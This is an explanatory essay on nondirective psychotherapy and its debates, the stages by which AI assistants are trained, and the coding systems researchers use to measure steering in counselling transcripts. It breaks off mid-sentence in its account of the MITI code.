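# Nondirectiveness as a training target for AI assistants, and its conflict with helpfulness

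## What is nondirective therapy, and how is an AI assistant trained?

Nondirective therapy is psychotherapy in which the therapist tries to understand the client without steering. The American psychologist Carl Rogers introduced it in the early 1940s, and therapists still practice it, mostly under the names client-centered and person-centered therapy. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs that run on large language models, which developers train to carry out requests. People use them for personal problems, such as family quarrels and career doubts, as well as for work such as spreadsheets. A developer could try to train an assistant to follow a person's thinking as Rogers tried to follow a client's. The aim would be nondirectiveness, the practice of not choosing a client's topics, goals, interpretations or decisions for them. Therapists have argued for some eighty years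 about what nondirectiveness rules out. An assistant's conversational habits come from several stages of training, any of which could make it more or less directive.

### Rogers's method and its names

According to Tudor (2022), in *Person-centred psychotherapy*, histories of the approach usually begin with a talk Rogers gave at the University of Minnesota on 11 December 1940. He described a "newer psychotherapy" that relied on the individual's own drive toward growth. His book *Counseling and Psychotherapy* followed in 1942, with a short chapter contrasting directive and nondirective counseling. A directive counselor identifies the problem, chooses a goal and leads the client to it, while a nondirective counselor leaves the problem and the goal with the client and works to recognize and clarify the feelings the client expresses. The book also included the case of a client Rogers called Herbert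 Bryan, apparently the first psychotherapy case to be recorded, transcribed in full and published.

Rogers explained what this required of counselors most clearly four years later, in a talk to hospital staff in Kansas. In that talk, *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) told counselors to refrain from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and even reassurance, which a kind listener usually offers first. A counselor who gives up all eight is left mainly with reflection, which means stating their understanding of what the client said or felt without adding advice.

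In that talk, Rogers contrasted his approach with a new psychoanalytic textbook by Franz Alexander and Thomas French, who also wrote of freeing the patient's capacities. But the therapist they described planned a strategy for each patient, deliberately varied how often they met and gave the patient directives about daily life. Rogers compared this confidence in the client to that of a mother who trusts her adolescent to make any decision she approves of. He also criticized his own work, finding "vestiges of subtle directiveness" in the Herbert Bryan case, the founding example of nondirective therapy.

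The therapy's name changed as Rogers's interests did. *Client-Centered Therapy* (1951) moved attention from the counselor's skill to the client, and *On Becoming a Person* (1961) moved it to the client as a whole person. By the 1980s people spoke of a "person-centered approach" that covered classrooms, workplaces and political conflict as well as therapy. Rogers wrote less about nondirectiveness in those years, though the therapist Marjorie Witty, in a chapter also titled *Client-Centered Therapy*, maintains that he held to it throughout his career.

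His mature theory is about the therapist's attitudes more than any technique. Rogers (1986), in yet another *Client-Centered Therapy*, describes three of them:

- Congruence, or genuineness. The therapist puts up no professional front, and what he or she expresses matches what he or she feels.
- Unconditional positive regard. The therapist accepts whatever the client is feeling at the moment, including resentment or fear. Rogers had specified in 1946 that acceptance involves neither approval nor disapproval, so a therapist can accept a client's rage at a brother without agreeing that the brother deserves it.
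- Empathic understanding. The therapist senses the client's feelings and what they mean to the client, and conveys that understanding.

Textbooks call these the core conditions. Rogers never used the phrase, as Rodgers and Tudor (2020) point out in *Person-centred therapy*; Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff coined it while turning the approach into teachable skills. Rodgers and Tudor object to it because it leaves out half the theory. Rogers's 1957 statement, which O'Hara reproduces in *Person-Centred Therapy*, has six conditions. Two of the other three are that two people are in psychological contact and that the client is in a state of inner conflict, "vulnerable and anxious". The last is that the client perceives the therapist's regard and understanding at least minimally, so on this account empathy does no good if the client doesn't perceive it.

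These attitudes rest on Rogers's assumption that every living organism has an actualizing tendency, a drive to grow and realize its potential. His favorite illustration, which Witty quotes, was that the potatoes in his family's cellar grew pale sprouts two or three feet long toward a small window in winter. Witty adds that the idea means people develop as far as their inner and outer circumstances allow, not that they are good.

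It is unclear how firmly this has been established. In 1946 Rogers called the client's capacities a discovery and thought the hypotheses he built on them were "rapidly becoming established as facts." These hypotheses were that clients know which areas they are ready to explore, back away from a subject before it causes panic, and know when therapy is over. Witty, writing decades later, instead says the actualizing tendency functions as an axiom in the theory. A therapist who takes it as an axiom will keep trusting the client through a bad month, but will also have trouble saying what could count against it.

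### What a session sounds like

Rogers's 1986 chapter prints much of a half-hour interview he held with Jan, a thirty-five-year-old woman, onstage in front of 600 workshop participants in Johannesburg. She describes two fears, one of marriage and children and one of aging. Rogers says he does not know which she would rather discuss first, and she picks aging. Later, after a long silence, she says she would like to give everything up and devote her life to music and dancing, but society forces people to work. A friend might have asked about her savings or encouraged her to do it, but Rogers tells her what he has heard, that she has something she really wants to do and feels society prevents her. When she asks him whether her two fears are connected, he answers that they seem connected in the way she has been talking about them. In his commentary, Rogers denies that he was being obstinate and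 explains that he believed the best answer could come only from her.

Jan has mentioned that she used to enjoy playing a "naughty little girl" in amateur theater, and she has been wishing for somebody who would see her through a frightening time. Later in the same interview, Rogers says that this may seem a silly idea, but he wishes one such friend could be the naughty little girl. Jan, puzzled at first, says that the girl disappeared about eighteen months ago, and Rogers remarks that maybe she ought to look her up. The next morning Jan credited this exchange with setting her searching for other lost parts of herself. Rogers attributes the remark to intuition that arose from being so deeply in her world. It seems clearly to be an interpretation with a suggestion attached, and both were on his 1946 list. One demonstration interview, written up by the therapist himself, can't settle much, but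 it shows that even Rogers did not always just reflect back what a client said.

Rogers's best-known client is Gloria, whom he interviewed for a 1965 training film. Brodley and Lietaer print the conversation in *Transcripts of Carl Rogers' Therapy Sessions*. Gloria, who is newly divorced, has lied to her nine-year-old daughter, who asked whether she had slept with a man since leaving the girl's father. She wants Rogers to tell her whether the truth would do harm. He says he wishes he could give her the answer. When she protests that he is going to let her stew, he says the matter is too private for him to decide, but he will help her work toward her own answer. She asks a third time, and he replies that perhaps she is not being fully honest with herself. His reply moves the conversation from the daughter to Gloria's self-acceptance, which they had already partly turned to. Later he asks what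 she wishes he would say, and she immediately answers that she wants him to tell her to be honest and take the risk that her daughter will accept her.

Rogers also guesses wrong in the transcript. He suggests that Gloria wants to *seem* perfect, and when she says she doesn't feel she is saying that, he drops the idea and asks to understand. Much of the case for calling his replies nondirective rests on this checking. Barbara Brodley, in her own *Client-Centered Therapy*, allows a therapist to use restatements, metaphors, questions and even inferential guesses, as long as the therapist uses them only to ask the client, "Is this what you mean?" Witty draws nearly the same line. She argues that a therapist who repeats a client's words to make the client feel understood is trying to produce an effect, while one who repeats them to check has no further aim. An observer reading a transcript would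 often have trouble telling which the therapist was doing.

Some clients find this maddening. In another volume of Brodley and Lietaer's *Transcripts of Carl Rogers' Therapy Sessions*, a behavior therapist code-named Vivian tells Rogers in 1984 that she would rather have volunteered for a hypnotist. She wants him to ask questions and take over. She asks why he lets her sit and struggle, and at one point requests behavioral rules for learning to sit quietly as he does. He tells her he gets the feeling she would like him to give her more, but he gives her no rules. She describes the interview as more of the struggling alone that fills the rest of her life, but by the end she says she feels much closer to him.

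Brodley, by contrast, holds that client-centered therapists should answer clients' questions. She considers it paternalistic to decide that an answer would be bad for the client, or that the question is really a bid for dependence. A therapist may decline, but only for a personal reason, such as not knowing enough. Part of what Rogers told Gloria fits that rule. His explanation for not answering Jan, that the best answer had to come from within her, fits less well, because it is a judgment about what is good for Jan. Two leading figures in client-centered therapy therefore disagree about how to respond to direct questions, which make up most of what people type to an AI assistant.

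### Content and process

Therapists distinguish content direction from process direction. Content direction is steering what a client talks about or concludes. Process direction is steering how the client works on it, such as whether to slow down, imagine a conversation, or attend to a feeling in the body. Classical client-centered therapy, as Witty and Brodley describe it, tries to avoid both. Several related therapies dropped one of these two restrictions.

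The philosopher Eugene Gendlin worked with Rogers at the University of Chicago in the 1950s. According to Marion Hendricks of the Focusing Institute, the Chicago group listened to hundreds of recorded sessions and found that success was associated with how clients attended to their experience and had little to do with what they talked about. Successful clients paused and searched for words to describe something vague. *The Client's Client* (Gendlin, 1984) calls this a felt sense, a bodily sense of a whole situation. In one example, a client is angry, has said why, and has nothing to add. In silence he notices something "heavy" that wants to stay angry, and then sees that without the anger he would let the matter slide, as he has often done before. Clients who never attended in this way tended to fail in therapy, so Gendlin began to teach the skill, which he named focusing. The teacher directs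 the process by giving instructions about how to attend, but leaves the content to the client.

Emotion-focused therapy goes further in the same direction. Laura Rice, a former student of Rogers, and her own student Leslie Greenberg combined Rogers's kind of therapeutic relationship with exercises from gestalt therapy, and Robert Elliott joined them in 1985. When a client criticizes himself, the therapist may suggest that he speak as the critic from one chair and answer from another. In *Emotion-focused therapy*, Elliott rules out lecturing, giving advice and trying to fix the client's problems, and prefers the term "process guiding" to the more common "process directive". He thinks therapists should guide because a client can go in circles if the therapist only follows. Traditional client-centered therapists objected. John Shlien, a longtime colleague of Rogers, told Elliott that the person-centered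 approach would do better to "die a noble death" than to come under the influence of people like him, and Brodley thought that proposing exercises violated the client's autonomy. Elliott's side replied that Rogers's conditions were necessary, and might be sufficient, but were not "efficient". This would not have persuaded Brodley, who holds that client-centered therapists would stay open to whatever process emerged in the client even if research found one process to be the most therapeutic.

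Motivational interviewing (MI) developed alongside this family of therapies. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983, based on his work with problem drinkers, and developed it further with Stephen Rollnick. Much like Rogers, an MI counselor reflects often, asks many open questions and gives little advice, but the counselor has a goal, such as less drinking, and tries to draw the reasons for it from the client. MI counselors listen for change talk, the client's own arguments for changing, and sustain talk, the arguments for staying the same. They ask for more change talk and reflect it more readily. Miller and Rollnick at one time defined the method as both client-centered and directive. The client makes the decision, but MI steers content, because the counselor influences which side of the argument gets more discussion, and process, through exercises such as having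 clients rate how ready they are to change.

### One sentence, six replies

Suppose a client says, "I keep thinking I should quit my job." The table gives six replies a helper might make.

| Kind of reply | Example | What it decides for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | "The thought of leaving keeps coming back." | Which part of the sentence to hold up; nothing about the job |
| Open question | "What is it about the job that makes you want to leave?" | What to talk about next, here the job's faults |
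| Interpretation | "Perhaps you've outgrown the place and feel guilty about it." | What the thought means |
| Information | "Many contracts require a month's notice." | Which facts matter, and that quitting is now a practical question |
| Suggestion | "You could look for something else before you resign." | Which option deserves attention |
| Instruction | "Don't quit until you have another offer." | What to do |

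The rows can't be ranked neatly by how directive they are. A client can dismiss a suggestion more easily than an interpretation, which may change how she sees herself and which she can't quickly check. Even with a reflection, the therapist chooses what to emphasize. "The thought of leaving keeps coming back" emphasizes the repetition, whereas "you feel you ought to go" emphasizes the word *should* and turns the conversation toward duty. The open question presupposes that the trouble lies in the job, though it looks neutral. A focusing teacher might say something that isn't in the table, such as "stay with that thought for a moment and notice where you feel it", which guides how the client works but leaves open what she will find.

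Whether the client asked for the information also matters. She didn't, so the reply about contracts changes the subject from whether to leave to how to leave. If she had said, "How much notice do I have to give?", the same reply would follow her lead, and Brodley would want the therapist to give it.

### How developers train an assistant

An assistant can produce any of the six, and its training makes some of them more likely than others. A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Given the sentence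 about quitting, it might go on with a diary entry, a forum thread or a scene from a novel. It might also produce a counselor's reflection, since the training text probably includes counseling textbooks and transcripts, but nothing in the training so far favors that response.

Instruction tuning trains the network to carry out users' requests instead of just continuing their text. Developers collect requests paired with replies they consider good, some written by people and many now by other models, and train the network on those replies, again one word at a time. The resulting instruction-tuned model also reproduces the habits of whoever wrote the examples. If every example reply to a personal worry ends in five tips, the model will tend to give five tips.

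Most developers go on to preference training, in which the model writes two replies to the same message and a person, or another model following written guidelines, picks the better one. Comparing two replies is quicker than writing a good one. If the two replies were the reflection and the suggestion in the table, a rater who admires Rogers and one who likes practical help could easily pick differently, and the record usually wouldn't include their reasons. Over many thousands of such records, the model learns to write the kind of reply the raters tended to favor.

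Developers can use the records to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a message and a reply and outputs a single score. They train it until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones, using a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The assistant then writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model, because the reward model only approximates its raters' preferences and training without some restraint can produce replies that score high but that no rater would like.

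Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, does not use a reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. DPO is simpler and takes less computing power. But in its basic form it learns only from the existing pairs, while a reward model can score new replies that the assistant generates during training.

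Developers can also change an assistant's manner without changing its weights, by using a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. They also now do a great deal of training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A computer cannot check whether someone should quit a job, so the example replies and preference judgments probably have the most influence on how an assistant responds to questions of that kind.

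## Why would a helper decline to steer?

A developer who wants an assistant to respond to a personal worry with a reflection instead of five tips needs a reason. Therapists have given two. Rogers thought that steering gets in the way of the client's growth. Some of his followers think that steering wrongs the client even when it helps. The two reasons usually lead to the same behavior, except when a client would do better with some direction.

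### Steering as an obstacle

Rogers came to his view through a failure early in his career, at a guidance clinic in Rochester, New York. He and a colleague had decided that a boy behaved badly because his mother rejected him, and over about twelve interviews Rogers gently tried to get her to see this. Nothing changed, and he and the mother agreed to stop. On her way out, she asked whether he ever counseled adults. She then sat down again and told him about her unhappy marriage, a story quite unlike the case history he had put together. Rogers mostly listened. Over many more interviews, the marriage improved and the boy's problems disappeared. The Belgian therapist Germain Lietaer reprints this account in *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers* and remarks that the rule against steering grew out of therapeutic need, not a preference for democracy.

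Put step by step, Rogers's reasoning was:

1. People have large resources for understanding themselves and changing how they live.
2. Those resources come into play when a helper is genuine, accepting and empathic.
3. A helper who advises, interprets or judges draws clients away from their own view of the problem, and so slows them down.
4. A helper who wants clients to grow should therefore not steer.

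Even kindness can hinder a client. Lietaer quotes two therapists, Tomlinson and Whitney, on what happens when a client says something painful and the therapist replies that it happens to many people. They suggest that the therapist is often relieving their own discomfort. The client learns that the pain is unimportant or unwelcome and never gets to explore it.

The Rochester case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rogers drew, because he had been steering the mother toward the wrong problem. If a counselor had asked about her marriage in the second interview, she might not have needed the next ten. Even if people have all the resources Rogers believed in, a hint can help them use those resources sooner. The claim that steering obstructs growth therefore needs its own evidence, and it could be true for some clients and some kinds of steering but not others.

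Some person-centered therapists decline to steer because they think nobody can predict what will help a particular client. Susan Stephen, in an article for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), cites Lisbeth Sommerbeck's warning against the "expert's mistake" of choosing an intervention because it helps the average person. Sommerbeck reasons that the therapist should follow the client's own process instead. But a therapist who can't predict whether advice will help can't predict whether reflection will either, and knowing what helps most people is better than knowing nothing.

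Every version of this argument is about what works for clients, so if they did better with more direction, Rogers's reason for withholding it would no longer hold.

### Steering as a wrong

Brodley's case for nondirectiveness did not depend on results. In a 1986 talk, she classed a therapy as person-centered if the therapist tries to work from the growth principle and Rogers's three attitudes. She treated client-centered therapy as one member of that group, distinguished by its extreme emphasis on nondirectiveness and by its usual form, in which the therapist checks what the client means. A client-centered therapist may use hypnosis, relaxation or behavioral exercises, but only when the client asks for them or comes to see a need for them during the conversation. In *The conceptual framework for the therapeutic approach used in phase 3 trials*, O'Donnell, Okano and colleagues (2024) make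 a similar distinction for therapists who treat trauma with the drug MDMA. They write that leading a breathing exercise at the patient's request makes a therapist active but not directive. Beyond such requests, Brodley wrote, nothing in client-centered therapy could justify directiveness, "regardless of the advantages" it might bring in a particular instance.

Brodley's main concern was the power imbalance between a vulnerable client who needs help and a therapist who can give it. She believed that unequal relationships always do some harm, so she wanted therapists to give up as much of their authority as they could. She also thought that clients feel trusted and free when someone they see as an authority doesn't act like one. That is again a claim about results, so her case rests on both kinds of reason.

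Barry Grant distinguished two kinds of nondirectiveness, instrumental and principled, in a 1990 paper. It is instrumental when a therapist refrains from steering because this helps the client grow, and only as far as it does. It is principled when a therapist refrains because respect for the client requires it, whatever the outcome. *非指示性に関するCainとGrantの論争* (Nakata (中田), Imabayashi (今林) and colleagues, 2015) summarizes Grant's paper in Japanese, along with the David Cain paper it answered and Cain's reply.

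Grant defends principled nondirectiveness on the ground that people have a right to direct their own lives. A helper who decides what someone needs and tries to bring it about, even if it is only insight or self-acceptance, makes a judgment that belongs to the other person. If respect for that right comes before any benefit, no benefit can justify steering. The therapist offers understanding and acceptance and hopes the client will use them. Grant compares this to love. His second reason, which he considers close to religion, is humility toward other people, whom one never fully knows.

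The answer depends largely on what counts as steering. Respect alone doesn't seem to rule out advice, since I can tell a friend that her plan looks risky and still respect her right to choose. Grant agrees, and says that principled nondirectiveness can sometimes look extremely directive. In Grant's view, a therapist may answer a request for advice, and may even volunteer an opinion if it comes spontaneously from a deeply held attitude of respect, but may not work out what would benefit the client and act on that.

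Suppose two therapists give a client the same tip about sleeping. The first has thought about the client's case and expects the tip to help. The second just thought of it and felt like saying it. Under Grant's account, the second therapist is preferable, though most clients would probably prefer the first. Grant's position is easier to accept for large matters, such as what kind of person a client should become, than for sleep.

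### Cain's objection

Cain's 1989 paper, to which Grant was replying, uses person-centered principles to argue against nondirectiveness. Person-centered therapists believe that clients are the best judges of what helps them. Clients learn in different ways, and some get little from a therapist who won't direct. Cain concludes that a therapist who stays nondirective with such a client has put a doctrine ahead of the person and is not person-centered.

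He illustrates this with a tennis student who wants a better forehand. An instructor who only encourages her to try different strokes may eventually get her there. But an instructor who really centered the lesson on her would find out how she learns best, and she might well say she'd like to watch him hit a few forehands.

Grant did not object to an instructor demonstrating a forehand to someone who asks. The instructor in his example would give his best answer or admit that he didn't know. Grant objected to assessing the client. To fit the method to a client's "learning style", the therapist has to form a theory of the client and decide what counts as growth and whether it is happening. Grant thought that such assessment, like diagnosis, had no place in client-centered therapy. He answered the complaint that nondirectiveness ties therapists' hands by distinguishing being tied from being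 disciplined, and added that few therapists can act freely and well until they have practiced restraint for a long time.

Cain replied, also in 1990, that Grant was guessing. He argued that a therapist can only hypothesize that nondirectiveness respects a client, and that only the client can say how it feels. Some of Cain's clients had found it confining or unproductive, or had felt that the therapist didn't much want to help. He had the impression that more than half of the clients who leave therapy do so because nondirectiveness doesn't suit them, though he offered no count. He also disputed that only Grant's side was moral, since he thought a therapist who cares whether clients benefit is acting morally too.

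Grant could fairly reply that a person can respect people's rights without their feeling it, for example by leaving their letters unopened. Cain's point is a stronger objection to therapists who say that nondirectiveness *communicates* respect, because that requires the client to perceive it.

Cain's own cases show how narrow his remaining disagreement with Grant is. Both men would respond to a client who says what she wants, but they disagree about a client who is stuck and doesn't know what to ask for. A woman Cain calls Sherry had such severe allergies that they held their sessions outdoors. He asked what she wanted from him, and she asked for practical advice. He suggested, among other things, a laptop so that she could work outside, and he reports that this sort of advice helped her more than anything else he did. Grant could have given it too, since she asked. Another client, Linda,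 lost interest in men as soon as she thought of marrying them. She was seeing nobody at the time, and she and Cain ran out of things to say. Cain asked what she wanted, and together they planned an activity to help her recognize her feelings, which she preferred to sitting and talking. Cain judged that she was not introspective and so was a poor fit for client-centered therapy, a judgment Grant would not make.

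Nakata and colleagues find Cain clearer and more persuasive, and parts of Grant's paper hard to follow. They are still drawn to Grant, and compare his therapist to Ryōkan, a Japanese monk who shared the sorrow of poor village children and simply wept. The argument continues in *The Person-Centered Journal* (2026), published by ADPCA, an American-founded association for the approach. It includes an article by Yiyi Yee Liu on whether therapy should be "person-centered or efficacy-centered".

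Therapists seem to find it difficult to stay nondirective under pressure. For *Learning and Change within Person-centred Therapy*, Renger, Macaskill and Naylor (2020) interviewed five experienced British therapists who also trained others. All five strongly favored nondirectiveness, and one said, "My role is not to direct, my role is to meet". Yet they also described explaining grief to clients, asking questions meant to challenge how clients saw themselves, and borrowing techniques from other therapies. Another remarked, "of course I've got an agenda!" The reason they gave most often was lack of time, because funders now commonly allow six to eight sessions. Five therapists can't represent a profession, and the interviewer favored a more active approach. Still, a commitment that gives way when therapists have few sessions looks more like Grant's instrumental kind than his principled kind.

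### Guiding the process

Experiential therapists, including Gendlin and the emotion-focused school, direct the process of therapy and leave the content to the client. They reason that clients know their own lives best, but therapists know more about how people change. If a therapist can guide how clients attend to their experience without influencing what they conclude, the clients lose nothing by accepting the guidance.

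Lietaer defends this by separating directivity from manipulation. By directivity he means everything a therapist does to move the work along, including exercises, questions, information and feedback. He thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a therapist is directive rather than how. A therapist can offer nearly any of these interventions respectfully or impose it. Warmth can also be imposed, and it can do a client great harm when it serves the therapist's own needs. Lietaer cites Gendlin as a model for responding when a client asks for the therapist's opinion. Gendlin gave his opinion briefly, explained how he reached it, added that it probably wouldn't fit because the client was a different person, and led the client back to their own train of thought.

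Brodley replied in a 1990 paper that directing a client's process is still direction. Nakata (中田, 2016) summarizes her argument in detail in *古典的クライエント中心学派（Classical Client-Centered Therapy）がGendlinを認めない論理から学ぶ*. Brodley argued that how people attend to an experience and what they find there are intertwined. Without instruction, a client says "I have all these excuses" or "I cry about it a lot of times". After a focusing instruction, she is more likely to say "It is like a heavy wall" or "It wants to scream". She has stopped speaking as a person with reasons and begun describing a part of herself from the outside. When a client explains why he never puts himself forward, a focusing therapist may also ignore the reasons and suggest that he attend to the feeling of being held back.

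Brodley also thought that a client-centered therapist trusts the whole person, while a focusing therapist trusts the person's experiencing, and only when it reaches a certain depth. Below that depth, the therapist feels responsible for raising it. In the worst case, the client is telling the therapist about her life and hoping for interest, while the therapist is listening for signs of a felt sense.

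Her examples don't show how often this happens, but they make it hard to believe that a therapist can direct the process without affecting the content. Lietaer largely concedes this. He says that therapists like himself give more support to clients who are becoming more autonomous and less bound by outside norms, which is a preference about content. He also quotes Rogers admitting that in groups he cared much less about the details of a man's quarrel with his wife than about what it meant to the man, and that people could call this directive if they liked. So the reply applies to Rogers as well. Some critics go further. Kahn (1999) argues in *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach* that therapists' unavoidable biases make consistent nondirectiveness impossible.

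According to Nakata, Lietaer falls back on the position that the client keeps the final say and the therapist doesn't push. That would not be enough for Brodley, because the therapist still comes to the client with a task in mind. Nakata, who sides with Brodley, anticipates the objection that this difference exists only in the therapist's mind. If a client couldn't tell the two therapists apart, Brodley would have to explain why it matters to the client which one she has. Brodley ended by asking for research comparing the effects of the two therapies.

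### Coercion and structure

Part of the trouble is that the word *directive* has two meanings, which Vansteenkiste, Williams and Resnicow (2012) distinguish in *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*. They support self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that everyone needs to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

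- A directive counselor may be a coercive one, who pushes clients to think, feel or act in a particular way. The opposite is a counselor who supports their autonomy.
- A directive counselor may also be one who provides structure, such as information, teaching and help with skills. The opposite is a counselor who leaves clients to manage alone. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe such a client as abandoned.

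They also distinguish autonomy from independence. A smoker who depends on a doctor's help to quit acts as autonomously as someone who quits alone, provided he wants to quit and wants the help. A smoker who quits alone out of guilt is independent but not autonomous. A counselor can also coerce a client while appearing to offer a choice, for instance by telling her that she is free to leave treatment but that many who leave fail to make it on their own.

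This weakens Rogers's claim that steering obstructs growth. If coercion is what obstructs growth, a therapist could explain, teach and suggest without doing the damage Rogers feared, as long as the client wanted it. It also somewhat weakens Brodley's objection to process guidance, since an exercise that a client willingly takes up would count as structure. It supports Cain's view, because the unhappy clients he describes felt that nobody was trying to help them, and their therapists seem to have mistaken abandonment for respect.

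Grant has to give up less than one might expect, because he already lets therapists help clients who ask for it. Vansteenkiste and colleagues also come close to his principle when they warn against supporting autonomy only to get clients to comply, since clients may sense the motive and feel controlled. If a smoker thought the matter through and decided not to quit for now, they would count that as a good outcome, while a helper whose only aim was to get the smoker to quit would have to count it as a failure.

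A weakness of the distinction is that it relies on how the client feels. A dietician who lectures an overweight man on fattening foods before asking what he knows will probably make him feel pushed, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues advise first finding out what he knows and wants. But a skilled persuader could ask the right questions, lead him to a goal the persuader chose, and leave him feeling entirely free. Grant and Brodley would object to that, but it is less clear that someone who checks only whether the client feels willing could.

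### Does giving clients what they want count as following them?

Cain's side of the argument has revived in Britain. In 2011 Mick Cooper and John McLeod proposed a pluralistic form of person-centered therapy, in which therapist and client discuss the client's goals and then agree on tasks and methods, including methods from other schools. Clients can use a form to say, for example, whether they would like more challenge or less silence. In *Non-Directivity*, Cooper asks what it would mean to be nondirective with a client who wants direction. In a survey he cites, about 65 percent of respondents wanted a structured, therapist-led approach and about 15 percent wanted an unstructured one. Telling the majority that they need to learn to live without structure would put the therapist's view ahead of theirs.

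In *Unnecessary and Incompatible*, Ong, Murphy and Joseph reject the proposal. They argue that a therapist who fits the service to stated wants treats the client as a customer and overlooks the person, and that therapists who act gentler or tougher on request can't be genuine. In their view, clients arrive in conflict with themselves, so they often want things that would keep them that way, such as a therapist who takes charge or who blames them for their misfortunes. Finding out what clients want is the work of therapy, so the first day is too early to ask. The paper also cites Rogers's 1951 view that therapists discover how much truth a hypothesis contains only by acting on it consistently, which someone who changes approach from client to client never does.

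That last point is a good reason for researchers to study pure forms of therapy, but a weaker one for keeping a particular client in a therapy that isn't helping. The point about divided clients is more serious, but a therapist who declines a client's request because the client isn't yet fit to know what she wants has made the sort of judgment that Brodley called paternalistic. Cooper's survey has limits too, because wanting a therapist to organize the sessions doesn't mean wanting to be told whether to leave a husband.

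The two sides differ less in practice than their language suggests. Ong and colleagues would teach a breathing technique to a client who wanted to learn one, and they maintain that person-centered therapy was always pluralistic in this sense. But they would wait for the client to raise it, while Cooper would ask. The debate has still become harsh. In *The Person-Centred Approach*, Cooper lists recent criticisms of his work, including "erroneous and logically fallacious" from Murphy and colleagues in 2025. His response is conciliatory, suggesting that his critics see the approach as a house, which needs to keep its shape, while he sees it as a tree. In the earlier essay he thought it might be time to drop the word *non-directivity*, but he would now make it central to the approach, using Stephen's definition of it as an attitude of trust in the client's agency, autonomy and capacity to grow.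 He also sees a difficulty with that definition, since therapists of other schools would say they trust their clients too.

### What a helper would have to do

Rogers's argument requires that the client grow, and Cain's requires that the client find the help useful. A helper who accepts either argument and learns that following the client isn't producing that result has to do something else. Self-determination theorists add that the client should be acting willingly.

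The experiential position comes closer to a rule of conduct, in which the therapist suggests how to attend, leaves the conclusions to the client, and stops if the client objects. Brodley's restriction on techniques is also a rule, and an observer could check a transcript against either one. Classical therapists dislike describing nondirectiveness as a rule. Paul Wilkins complains that people have reduced nondirectiveness to a set of passive behaviors in which the therapist mechanically reflects what the client says.

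Grant asks therapists to hold an attitude, and the same sentence can be consistent with it or violate it. Stephen, following Grant, says a therapist can't switch the attitude on and off depending on whether it seems likely to help.

A developer could write a rule of conduct for a nonhuman helper and check its replies against the rule, and could ask users whether they got the result they wanted. It is harder to say what it would take for a program to have Grant's attitude. That attitude consists largely in not trying to bring anything about in the other person, and people disagree about whether programs try to do anything. But the company that builds the program could hold the principle itself, and decide that its assistant won't steer people because they have a right to run their own lives. The company's own data would test that decision if it showed that users did better with more steering.

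## How is steering measured in a conversation?

An observer needs a list of things to look for when checking a helper's replies against a rule of conduct, and psychotherapy researchers have written such lists since the early 1940s. They work from recordings, partly because therapists of different schools describe their aims in much the same way. *A study of counselor and student-counselor reaction to a client's verbalizations* (Wasserman, 1959) summarizes research in which Fred Fiedler had eight psychoanalytic, nondirective and eclectic therapists rate statements about the ideal therapeutic relationship. The correlations between any two therapists' ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The more expert psychoanalytic therapists agreed more closely with the nondirective expert than with less expert psychoanalytic therapists.

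### Early codes for counselor statements

Elias Porter, a student of Rogers at Ohio State University, built a checklist of counselor statements for his 1941 doctorate and trained judges to apply it to phonograph recordings. Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch report that the judges could reliably place counselors on a continuum from directive to nondirective, and that Gump got similar results with client-centered and psychoanalytic recordings a year after Porter published. Rogers reported in 1942 that the directive counselors in Porter's recordings talked nearly three times as much as their clients, while the nondirective counselors talked less than half as much as theirs. In 1945 William Snyder coded both counselors' and clients' statements in 48 interviews from six cases, so researchers could study what clients do after each kind of reply.

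Later systems classified replies by what they do, regardless of topic. Clara Hill's 1978 system has fourteen categories, including open question, restatement, reflection, interpretation, direct guidance and approval, and each counselor statement goes into exactly one. It works well for comparing groups. Ross (1994), for example, applied it to half-hour interviews by twenty counselors and found that master's students relied more on approval and small encouragements, while the most experienced psychologists interpreted more. But because coders must choose one category, they can't record that a question also contained a suggestion.

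In a scheme William Stiles published in 1979, the coder decides three things about each utterance: whose experience it concerns, whether the speaker presumes to know something about the other person's experience, and whose viewpoint the speaker takes. Each decision has two possible answers, which gives eight kinds of utterance. Reflections and interpretations both concern the client's experience and presume to know it, but a reflection takes the client's viewpoint and an interpretation takes the therapist's. A question presumes no such knowledge, but it takes the speaker's viewpoint. Stiles considers speakers more directive the more often they speak from their own viewpoint, so questions count toward directiveness along with advice. The coder classifies every utterance twice, once by grammar and once by intent. For example, "Could you stay with that feeling?" is a question by grammar and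 advice by intent.

Coders find some of these judgments much harder than others. In *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists sorted therapists' turns into ten categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 for inquiry and 0.65 for reflecting and validating. They scored only 0.34 for challenging the client and 0.19 for supporting change, which includes drawing out the client's own reasons to change. These last two categories were rare, which lowers this statistic, but the psychologists scored 0.58 for teaching the client about a problem or treatment, which was rarer still. Coders seem to recognize questions more easily than signs that a therapist favored something.

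### The MITI

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is the most widely used measure of how well a counselor practices motivational interviewing (MI). Researchers derived it from the longer Motivational Interviewing Skills Code (MISC) so that a coder could score 20 minutes of a session in one pass. According to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, from CASAA, an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, the shorter code had to leave out the client's change talk.

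Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, require the coder to know the change goal, such as drinking less, before starting. The coder then gives four global ratings from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down:

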